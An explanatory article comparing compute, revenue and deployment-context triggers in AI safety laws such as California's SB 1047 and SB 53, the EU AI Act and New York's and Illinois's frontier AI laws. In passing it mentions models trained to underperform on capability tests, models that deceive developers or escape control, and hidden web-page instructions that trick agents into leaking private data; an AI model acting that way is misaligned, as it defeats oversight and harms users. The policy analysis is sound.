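# Compute and Size Thresholds versus Deployment-Context Triggers in AI Safety Regulation

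## What a regulatory trigger is and how the dispute arose

A regulatory trigger is the fact that brings a firm, a product or an activity under a legal duty. Many triggers are thresholds, which compare a measured quantity with a fixed value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives some American examples: a bank with $250 billion or more in assets gets closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and a business with ten or fewer employees is exempt from some record-keeping on workplace injuries.

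Laws on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) need triggers as well, and legislators have mostly designed them in two ways. Some triggers depend on a number, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the yearly revenue of the company that trained it. Others depend on where an organisation uses a system, for instance in hiring, lending or medicine. The two designs cover different firms. A laboratory that trains a very large model meets a numerical trigger whatever its customers do with the model, while a bank that screens loan applicants with a small program meets only one based on use.

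### Triggers and duties

A trigger determines who has to obey a law, and lawmakers choose the duties separately. Typical duties in AI safety law are publishing a safety framework (a document on how the developer finds and limits dangers in its models), testing models before release, reporting incidents to the authorities and paying for an outside audit.

Two Californian bills cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations but attach very different duties to that threshold. The governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in 2024, and SB 53 became law in 2025. SB 1047, whose text is in the AI law database AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required a developer to build in a way to shut its model down, test whether the model could cause mass harm, hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.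 It would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

SB 53 requires less than SB 1047. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer above the threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. These larger developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, instead of undergoing the yearly audit that SB 1047 required.

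A person can accept a bill's threshold and still reject the bill, or support its duties but think they fall on the wrong firms. Arguments about AI laws often treat the threshold and the duties as a single issue.

### The terms in the statutes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step on numbers stored as digits with a scaling exponent. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 100 trillion trillion operations.

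The figure is a total number of operations, but people often mistake it for a speed. The law blog Inside Global Tech, for example, gave SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". The bill did use a speed elsewhere, 10^20 operations per second, to define the large computing clusters whose operators would have had to vet their customers. A cluster running at that speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations.

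A developer is the firm that trains a model, and a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The EU's AI Act (*Article 3*, European Commission) uses the wider term "provider", which also covers a firm that has someone else build a system and then markets it under its own name. One company can hold several of these roles at once, and a law that names only one role will not cover the others.

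A general-purpose model can perform many distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many different products. American texts usually call it a foundation model. "Frontier model" has more than one meaning. Bommasani and colleagues use it for the most capable foundation models. SB 53 uses it for any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on additional data) or other material modification. The statute thus uses compute as a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. An equally capable model trained with less compute than the threshold would be a frontier model in the ordinary sense but not under SB 53.

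A key term for triggers based on deployment context is "intended purpose", which the AI Act defines as the use a system's provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Whether such a trigger applies therefore depends a good deal on how the provider describes the system's use.

### SB 1047 and the veto

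Foley & Lardner, a law firm that analysed SB 1047 in July 2024, traced the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations to President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor's administration has since rescinded (Foley & Lardner, 2024). Before the bill's sponsors settled on the number alone, a version covered models that either exceeded it or belonged to a class defined by what one could reasonably expect of them, according to a spring analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

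By the time the legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, it had dropped that alternative and added a cost threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "covered model" had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. The bill also covered any firm that fine-tuned someone else's covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year.

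When one dollar buys 10^18 operations, training a new model with 10^26 operations costs $100 million, so the bill's two thresholds coincide. Once computing becomes cheaper than that, a developer can pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and not be covered, so the dollar threshold decides which new models are covered. Falling prices would have narrowed the bill's reach unless developers' spending kept growing.

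That May, Colorado had enacted a statute against algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of people by automated decisions. Foley & Lardner noted that Colorado regulated by business sector or application, while SB 1047 regulated by model alone. SB 1047 also addressed different harms, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and grave crimes by models acting with little human oversight. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) recounts, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support.

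Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he complained that the bill ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and this complaint has shaped the debate since. He also thought the bill was too broad, since it applied stringent standards to the most basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it". He added that smaller, specialised models might turn out just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

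These objections have different remedies. If small models may be dangerous, the natural remedy is to test models of all sizes for dangerous abilities, whereas if the setting matters most, it is to list the uses to be regulated. Newsom framed the choice as between cost and computation and a system's actual risks. Either remedy is consistent with a focus on actual risks, and he did not pick one.

His charge about basic functions is a fair criticism of the trigger but less fair of the bill as a whole. The bill required protocols and audits for every covered model, however mundane its use, but it banned release only if the particular model was judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical decisions and sensitive data are also closer to Colorado's concerns than to those of SB 1047, which addressed harms such as biological weapons, and someone seeking help with such a weapon need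 not work in a high-risk sector.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay published the month after the veto, answered Newsom by separating the trigger from the duty. Compute would determine only which models a developer has to test, and the test results would determine whether any restriction follows. The essay concedes that compute is a poor guide to some present harms, including racial bias and non-consensual sexual imagery, so the disagreement is narrower than the veto message suggests.

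### Four kinds of threshold and three tests

Newsom had paired his veto with a request for advice from three scholars, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which their working group published in June 2025, takes no position on any bill. It does supply the vocabulary that much of the later argument has used. Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure:

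- **Developer:** a property of the company, such as its headcount or revenue.
- **Cost:** what went into making the model. Training compute belongs here, and so does SB 1047's $100 million.
- **Model:** what the finished model can do, for instance its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities.
- **Impact:** how far the model reaches once it is in use. The EU's rules for very large online platforms, which start at 45 million monthly users, are a precedent.

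Deployment context does not quite fit this scheme. The working group places it under impact, reasoning that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount, and lists employment, education, housing, health and criminal justice as the uses that count. But a type of use is a category, with no number to compare with a fixed value, so a context trigger is not strictly a threshold. This difference affects how it could be measured.

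By default, they advise choosing the measure that fits the law's purpose. For example, a legislature that wants to spare startups can exempt small firms, while one that fears misuse of a particular ability can use test results. If the best-fitting measure is impractical, the legislature may have to use a proxy. They offer three criteria for comparing possible proxies.

Determination time is when the quantity becomes known. A developer can estimate compute before training, to plan its budget, but it gets test results only once the model exists and learns about impact only after release. An early answer gives firms time to prepare. Some duties depend on one, because a developer cannot follow rules on training data if it learns only after deployment that they applied. Measurability is how easy the quantity is to measure and how far people agree on the method. External verifiability is whether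 anyone outside the regulated firm can check the answer.

The table applies these tests to the triggers at the centre of the dispute.

| Trigger | When it becomes known | How easily one can measure it | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly easily, except where one firm builds on another's model | Partly, through the operators of computing facilities |
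| Revenue | At the end of the accounting year | Easily, by ordinary accounting, though affiliates complicate the sum | Yes for listed companies, less so for private ones |
| Deployment context | Before sale for a single-purpose system, often only after release for a general-purpose model | With difficulty, because it takes legal interpretation | With difficulty, because the use happens inside the deployer's organisation |

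The exception in the compute row arises under SB 53. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out that the law does not make clear whether a company that fine-tunes another firm's model must add the original training compute to its own. If it must, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by adapting a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify) for customer service. If it doesn't have to, firms that sell products close to the frontier could stay outside the law by building on such models.

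Context triggers do worst in the table, and recent experience in Europe and New York partly supports this. Guidance on which systems count as "high-risk" under the AI Act was due in February 2026. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that a draft came out on May 19. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) add a list of practical examples to the legal categories, which suggests that the categories need interpretation.

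New York City regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion, but employers largely decide whether the law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found this led to widespread "null compliance", in which an outsider who sees no sign of compliance cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has concluded it is exempt. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). This was partly because the enforcing agency handled complaints badly and reviewed compliance inaccurately, and a better agency might do better with the same trigger.

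The three tests measure how workable a trigger is, not whether it picks out the dangerous systems. Revenue, for example, scores very well in the table but doesn't directly show what a company's model can do. A legislature still has to ask whether a workable trigger fits its purpose.

California has since written the tests into law. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the factors the department must weigh when it reviews SB 53's definitions. They include how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple the determination is and whether outside parties can verify it. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. In August 2026, the entry for them in the State of California's official register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none on file.

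### Several triggers in one law

A law can combine several triggers. SB 1047 covered only models that met both a compute and a cost condition, which narrowed its scope. The early version was wider because models could also qualify through an alternative class. SB 53 uses compute to determine which developers it covers and revenue to determine which of them have heavier duties. The AI Act has a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models and a separate list of high-risk uses. Bommasani and colleagues advise against relying on training compute alone.

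The open question is therefore which trigger the main duties should depend on, and for which harms. California's position changed less than the veto message suggested it would. SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. It dropped the $100 million condition, added a revenue tier, and made the duties much lighter. Which developers the law covers still does not depend on whether their systems operate in high-risk settings.

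## The case for training-compute thresholds

The standard argument for thresholds like SB 53's comes from Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" but defend using it to decide which models deserve a closer look. Decisions about restricting a model would rest on better evidence, gathered later.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a longer legal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, reaches much the same conclusion. It comes mainly from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Heim is an author of both works, so the legal article develops the argument more than it independently confirms it.

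### Why operations might track danger

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on the training data. Researchers call the size of those errors the loss. Experiments have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which loss falls as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or it pursues aims its developer did not intend. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure affects more people.

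Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is imprecise. Some abilities appear to emerge suddenly, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks. Risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well society can defend itself, neither of which can be determined from a model's properties.

Without its practical advantages, a compute threshold would be a worse choice for a legislature than measuring capability directly. Many of those advantages concern timing. A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, so it can protect the model from theft during training. It can't test the model's capabilities until it has already spent the money to train it.

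Capability tests have other weaknesses as triggers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that no standard method exists, that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score, and that testers can rarely prove a model lacks an ability. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the tests that determine whether the law applies. Compute is harder to manipulate this way because using less of it, with the same methods, generally produces a weaker model. But a firm could still avoid the threshold by training several models that each fall below it and combining their outputs.

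Outsiders can check compute without seeing a model's design or training data. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate from those records how many operations a customer has used. This works less well for a developer that trains in its own data centres, because no outside supplier can confirm its figures.

Compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms and university laboratories from regulation. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and they count only the final run, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

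Developing a model can cost far more than renting the chips for its final training run. At the rental rate, the final run of OpenAI's GPT-4, estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, would have cost about $15 million, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that developing the model cost "much more" than $100 million. Firms that cross these thresholds are therefore probably richer than the rental figures suggest. But the thresholds protect small firms less as computation gets cheaper. The computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, and at that pace a run of 10^26 operations would cost $7 million after about seven years.

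### How to count training compute

One method of estimating training compute multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand of these chips would take about a year to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice, because training rarely keeps chips at full speed.

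The other method starts from the model's design, so a developer can use it before buying or renting any chips. For the large language models in common use, a standard approximation is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter to produce its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.

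Take a model with 400 billion parameters, all of them in use for every token, and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American figure of 10^26. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B is an existing model of this size, with about 405 billion parameters, and Pistillo and colleagues place it among the models above 10^25.

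The formula also shows why the threshold is hard to avoid. To stay below 10^25 with the same data, the developer would have to shrink the model to about 110 billion parameters. To keep all 400 billion, it would have to train on about 4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. If the scaling laws hold, either change would make the model worse.

Lawmakers and researchers agree less on which operations to include. The AI Act counts everything meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training alone, and that developers fine-tune a model so often that recounting each time would be a burden. They add that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute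 as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of.

That last reason depends on fine-tuning continuing to use little compute. They also acknowledge that improvements made after pre-training can match the effect of a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They propose setting the threshold with those improvements in mind and testing the improved model. For most models, the choice of method makes no legal difference. Adding 14% to the example above gives 4.1 × 10^25, which is still between the two thresholds. But the choice matters for a model just below a threshold. Adding 14% to a pre-training run of 9 × 10^25 operations brings the total to just over 10^26.

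There is also no standard method for measuring training compute. Heim and Koessler consider the details unimportant because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold each year. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the largest models, but a company whose estimate is close to the threshold still needs to know whether it is covered.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler describe the threshold as an initial filter. In outline, the process runs as follows:

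1. While planning a training run, the developer estimates its compute. If the estimate is below the threshold, the special duties do not apply.
2. If the estimate is above it, the developer notifies the regulator and takes basic precautions, such as securing the model against theft.
3. Once the model exists, the developer tests it for dangerous abilities and assesses the risks.
4. The results determine what happens next. A model with dangerous abilities needs safeguards to match, while the developer of a harmless one can drop precautions that have proved unnecessary.

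Under this design, a crude measure should trigger only cheap and reversible duties, and a regulator should base expensive or lasting ones on a measure closer to the actual risk. The regulator therefore starts with compute, which is crude but available early, and decides about restrictions using test results, which take longer and cost more to get but are more informative. Transformer's reply to Newsom relied on the same division. Heim and Koessler find a precedent in the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological risk assessments start by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and go on to a full study only if it does.

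Defenders of training-compute thresholds regard them as the lightest workable form of regulation, mainly because they leave most developers alone. According to Pistillo and colleagues, only two models exceeded 10^23 operations in 2017, but more than 200 did by the time they wrote. A threshold at that level would burden many firms whose models had shown no extreme risk, as well as the regulator that had to read their reports. By contrast, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the models in the EU's top class as the work of "a handful of companies". Testing every model for dangerous abilities would cost far more, and thorough tests can strain the budget of a small company or a university group.

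If the filter selects a harmless model, the developer bears only the small burden of a notification and some tests, and can still release the model. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because a model below the threshold gets no scrutiny from this part of the law.

A legislature can still make the regulation heavy by attaching duties that go well beyond notification and testing, as SB 1047 did.

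Heim and Koessler also limit the harms for which they consider compute relevant. Discrimination in hiring or education depends on how an organisation uses a system, so they want rules based on the application, usually without regard to compute. Copyright and privacy problems can arise with general-purpose models of any size, so the rules should cover all of them. Liability and criminal law should not depend on compute at all. In a complete body of AI law, they write, most requirements would be triggered by something other than compute. Their position is consistent with much of Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings, but it keeps compute thresholds for large-scale harms such as attacks with biological weapons.

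### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, came close to a pure filter. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, describe how they protected the finished model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not itself require those tests, but Heim and Koessler think the reporting duty pushed companies to run them, because a developer with no results to share would have looked irresponsible.

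The threshold was aimed at future models. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above it.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because of fears that somebody might use one to design a pathogen. Heim and Koessler are unsure that compute thresholds work for these models. Researchers have not established scaling laws well for specialised biological tools, and data quality matters more to what the tools can do. The tools also need roughly a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to be useful could cover many laboratories.

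Pistillo and colleagues also note a gap in the wording. The lower threshold applied only if the training data were "primarily" biological, so a developer could have trained a model on every known protein sequence, mixed in a larger quantity of ordinary text, and faced only the 10^26 threshold.

The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Pistillo and colleagues argue that compute could still matter in American courts even with no threshold in force. In a negligence case, a judge might treat very high training compute as a sign that the developer should have foreseen serious misuse. If a company had promised safety measures proportionate to its models' abilities, compute could help show what the promise required. These are predictions about how courts might reason, and a developer could not plan around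 them as it can around a numerical threshold.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act uses training compute as evidence of capability. It places stricter duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class that includes any model with "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated to July 27, 2026, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

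The EU's lower threshold covered existing models from the start. Estimates from 2024 put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above it. Compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, or tenfold in about twenty months, so a fixed threshold that once identified the most advanced models soon covers many that are large but no longer among the most advanced. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold.

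A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. A firm that had committed to the 3.6 × 10^25 run in the example above would know it was going to pass 10^25, so the two weeks could begin before training started.

With the notification, the developer may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model should not be in the class. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require these arguments to be based on the model's capabilities. The burden of proof is on the developer, which will usually have to test the model to make its case. A successful rebuttal therefore spares it the later duties but not the testing.

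A developer whose model stays in the class must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties add to the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models. They have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

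The mitigation and security duties seem to go beyond a filter, since a presumption based on compute triggers them. Heim and Koessler nevertheless think the Act mostly fits their scheme. They treat cybersecurity as a precaution that a developer should take before it knows the test results. They expected the code of practice, a detailed guide to meeting the duties, to vary the required mitigations according to each model's test results. The Act permits that reading but does not spell it out, so how closely the EU's rule resembles a filter depends largely on the code and on how the Commission applies it.

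## The case for thresholds on the developer's revenue or spending

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the main trigger in frontier AI laws be a property of the company, such as its research budget. The Carnegie Endowment published the paper in July 2025, and Ball co-wrote it before joining the US Office of Science and Technology Policy.

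Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Research counts only if its stated or foreseeable aim is a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and adapt or reason at least about as well as a typical person. They offer the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine several tests.

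The threshold is high. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so $1 billion would pay for about fourteen such runs, or fewer once the company has paid its researchers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems. Their proposal addresses new dangers that such systems may create, including large-scale cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. It does not cover narrow programs, such as one that processes insurance claims.

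They also leave open which duties the law would impose. A law with this trigger could require only disclosures, or it could have regulators supervise AI laboratories as closely as they supervise nuclear power plants.

### Why regulate the company

A legislature that defines frontier models by a technical property has to keep up with new training methods, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that training compute will keep predicting what models can do. They expect the firms at the frontier, and the amounts those firms spend, to change more slowly than the technology, and they think legislators without technical training could follow those changes more easily. They seem more likely to be right about the firms than about the amounts. If spending at the frontier keeps rising, a fixed $1 billion threshold will eventually cover companies well behind the frontier, much as a fixed compute threshold does.

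A company trigger also avoids the question of when a model is new. Developers often fine-tune existing models, combine them or build software around them, so a law that requires a report with each new model must say how large a change makes a model new. If every small adjustment counts, developers would have to write reports constantly, but a definition that excludes small adjustments could miss an important change.

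Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, a covered company would report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in the models it was training, storing or running. Between those reports, it would also have to report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether or not it considered the result a new model. Someone would still have to define "major" and "substantial". Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that new capabilities will remain difficult to find and measure, but they attribute this to the technology rather than to a badly chosen legal category.

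The broadest argument for thresholds on a developer's revenue or spending is that some dangers do not come from one model alone. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or the company might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such sabotage. A developer might also use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the danger would depend partly on the developer's staff, strategies and other software.

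These examples support broad duties more strongly than they support a company trigger. A law can use compute to decide which developers it covers and then regulate how those developers vet employees and guard secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid of this kind, in which training a single model above 10^26 operations would bring the developer's wider conduct under the law. They think it could be a sensible intermediate step, although it would keep some of the drawbacks of counting compute.

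A spending threshold has a clearer advantage over a trigger based on dangerous abilities. If a law applied only to developers whose models had shown such abilities, a developer could stay outside it by not looking for them. It couldn't avoid a spending threshold this way, because its research budget doesn't depend on what its tests find. This advantage, which compute thresholds share, matters to Ball and Ramakrishnan because they think regulation's main task, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers learn what the risks are.

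Finally, a high spending threshold exempts start-ups and lets a regulator with few technical experts concentrate on a handful of firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the threshold would miss much smaller developers if dangerous abilities spread to them, but argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

### The comparison with banks and drugs

American law already regulates some industries mainly by company and others mainly by product. Many financial institutions face different requirements depending on their size. Requirements for medicines apply primarily to the particular drug.

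Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how each product becomes dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug company can usually do little to make a pill more dangerous after shipping it. Drug development also changes little from year to year, while financial products change quickly and vary between firms.

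On this reasoning, company-wide rules suit an industry in which the danger depends on how each firm operates from day to day, while product rules suit one in which a regulator can examine a product once and rely on the result for years. A legislature can use both. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that in finance, consumer protection laws regulate certain products alongside the rules for institutions.

Frontier AI resembles banking in that a model's safety can change after release. Users find ways around its safeguards, and outsiders hide instructions in web pages to trick an AI agent into revealing private information. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses relied on one system, a successful attack could cause failures across the economy, even if the model could not help anyone build a weapon. The developer would have to keep monitoring the system, and how well it did so would depend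 on how the company was run.

The comparison fits open-weight models less well. Once people have downloaded one, its developer cannot fix their copies, so a check before release matters more than good management afterwards.

Research spending is also an awkward trigger for rules aimed at an economy-wide failure, because that danger depends on how many people rely on a system. A company could spend $1 billion on research before it had any customers. Spending is a better guide to the dangers that arise inside a laboratory, such as theft, sabotage and the use of experimental models.

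### Three state laws with a compute and a revenue threshold

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws similar to the hybrid, but with revenue in place of research spending. The definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) are nearly identical. The New York text amends the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

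All three laws define a frontier developer by SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, and a company qualifies as soon as it starts to train a model above that threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include a parent company, subsidiaries and companies under the same control, so a small frontier developer counts as large if its parent has enough revenue.

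Revenue alone does not bring a company under these laws. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties under them unless it trains a frontier model. New York's law also does not cover companies that only use other firms' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

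The three laws also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

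The New York and Illinois laws follow SB 53 in requiring transparency and incident reports from every frontier developer. All three laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The table lists the main dates, the reporting deadlines and the heavier duties.

| Provision | Who it applies to | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date signed | – | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
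| Start date | – | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | All frontier developers | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Published safety framework | Over $500 million only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessments in transparency reports | Over $500 million only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
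| Regular summaries of risks from internal use, by default every three months | Over $500 million only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns | Over $500 million only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and a share of the regulator's costs | Over $500 million only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | Over $500 million only | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaking the main duties | Over $500 million only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

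Smaller frontier developers have duties under all three laws, but the main civil penalties apply only to large ones (last row). For example, a developer with $200 million in revenue that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law but doesn't risk those penalties.

Registration is the newest of the heavier duties. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register. They must disclose their main owners and pay for the office that supervises them, and the state can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day.

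Only Illinois requires an outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements and assesses its internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to the National Law Review.

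The safety frameworks address many of the company-wide dangers in Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, how they govern themselves internally and how they manage the risks of using their own models. But whether a developer must publish a transparency report still depends on whether a model is new or "substantially modified". All three laws leave large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide this. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what standard they use.

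### How the revenue threshold reached $500 million

An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

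The committee explains that the two tiers place the stricter duties on better-resourced companies while keeping a minimum for every frontier developer. That is a reason to have a revenue threshold, but it does not show why the threshold should be $500 million rather than $100 million. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have counted as large under the old figure but does not under the new one. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The legislature was more cautious, acknowledging in its findings in AGORA's copy of the law that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that California may then need more legislation.

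The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The 2026 amendment replaced the spending threshold with California's revenue threshold. Total spending can only rise, so a company that had passed the original threshold would have stayed above it. Under the revenue threshold, a company leaves the heavier tier the year after its revenue falls to $500 million or less.

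### What revenue and research spending measure

Revenue is meant to show whether a company can afford the heavier duties. SB 53 makes this explicit by directing the California Department of Technology to recommend updates so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced frontier developers". Research spending is meant to show how much effort a company is putting into building advanced AI, and so how likely it is to be at the frontier.

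Revenue is an imperfect measure even of a developer's resources, because it leaves out money from investors. A start-up that has raised $3 billion, spends $1.5 billion a year on advanced AI research and has $50 million in revenue would be well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. It could easily pay for a safety framework, but in California it would have only the lighter duties even if it trained a frontier model.

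A retailer with $20 billion in revenue that spends $200 million on AI research and trains one model just above 10^26 operations would be subject to California's heavier duties but fall far below the $1 billion spending threshold. The retailer can afford to comply, but it is probably not among the companies that most need oversight.

The measures also differ in timing. A company whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only in 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording counts planned spending, so it could cover a company in the first year of a major research effort, before it has spent the money. But the company can revise its plans, and they are harder for outsiders to check than its accounts.

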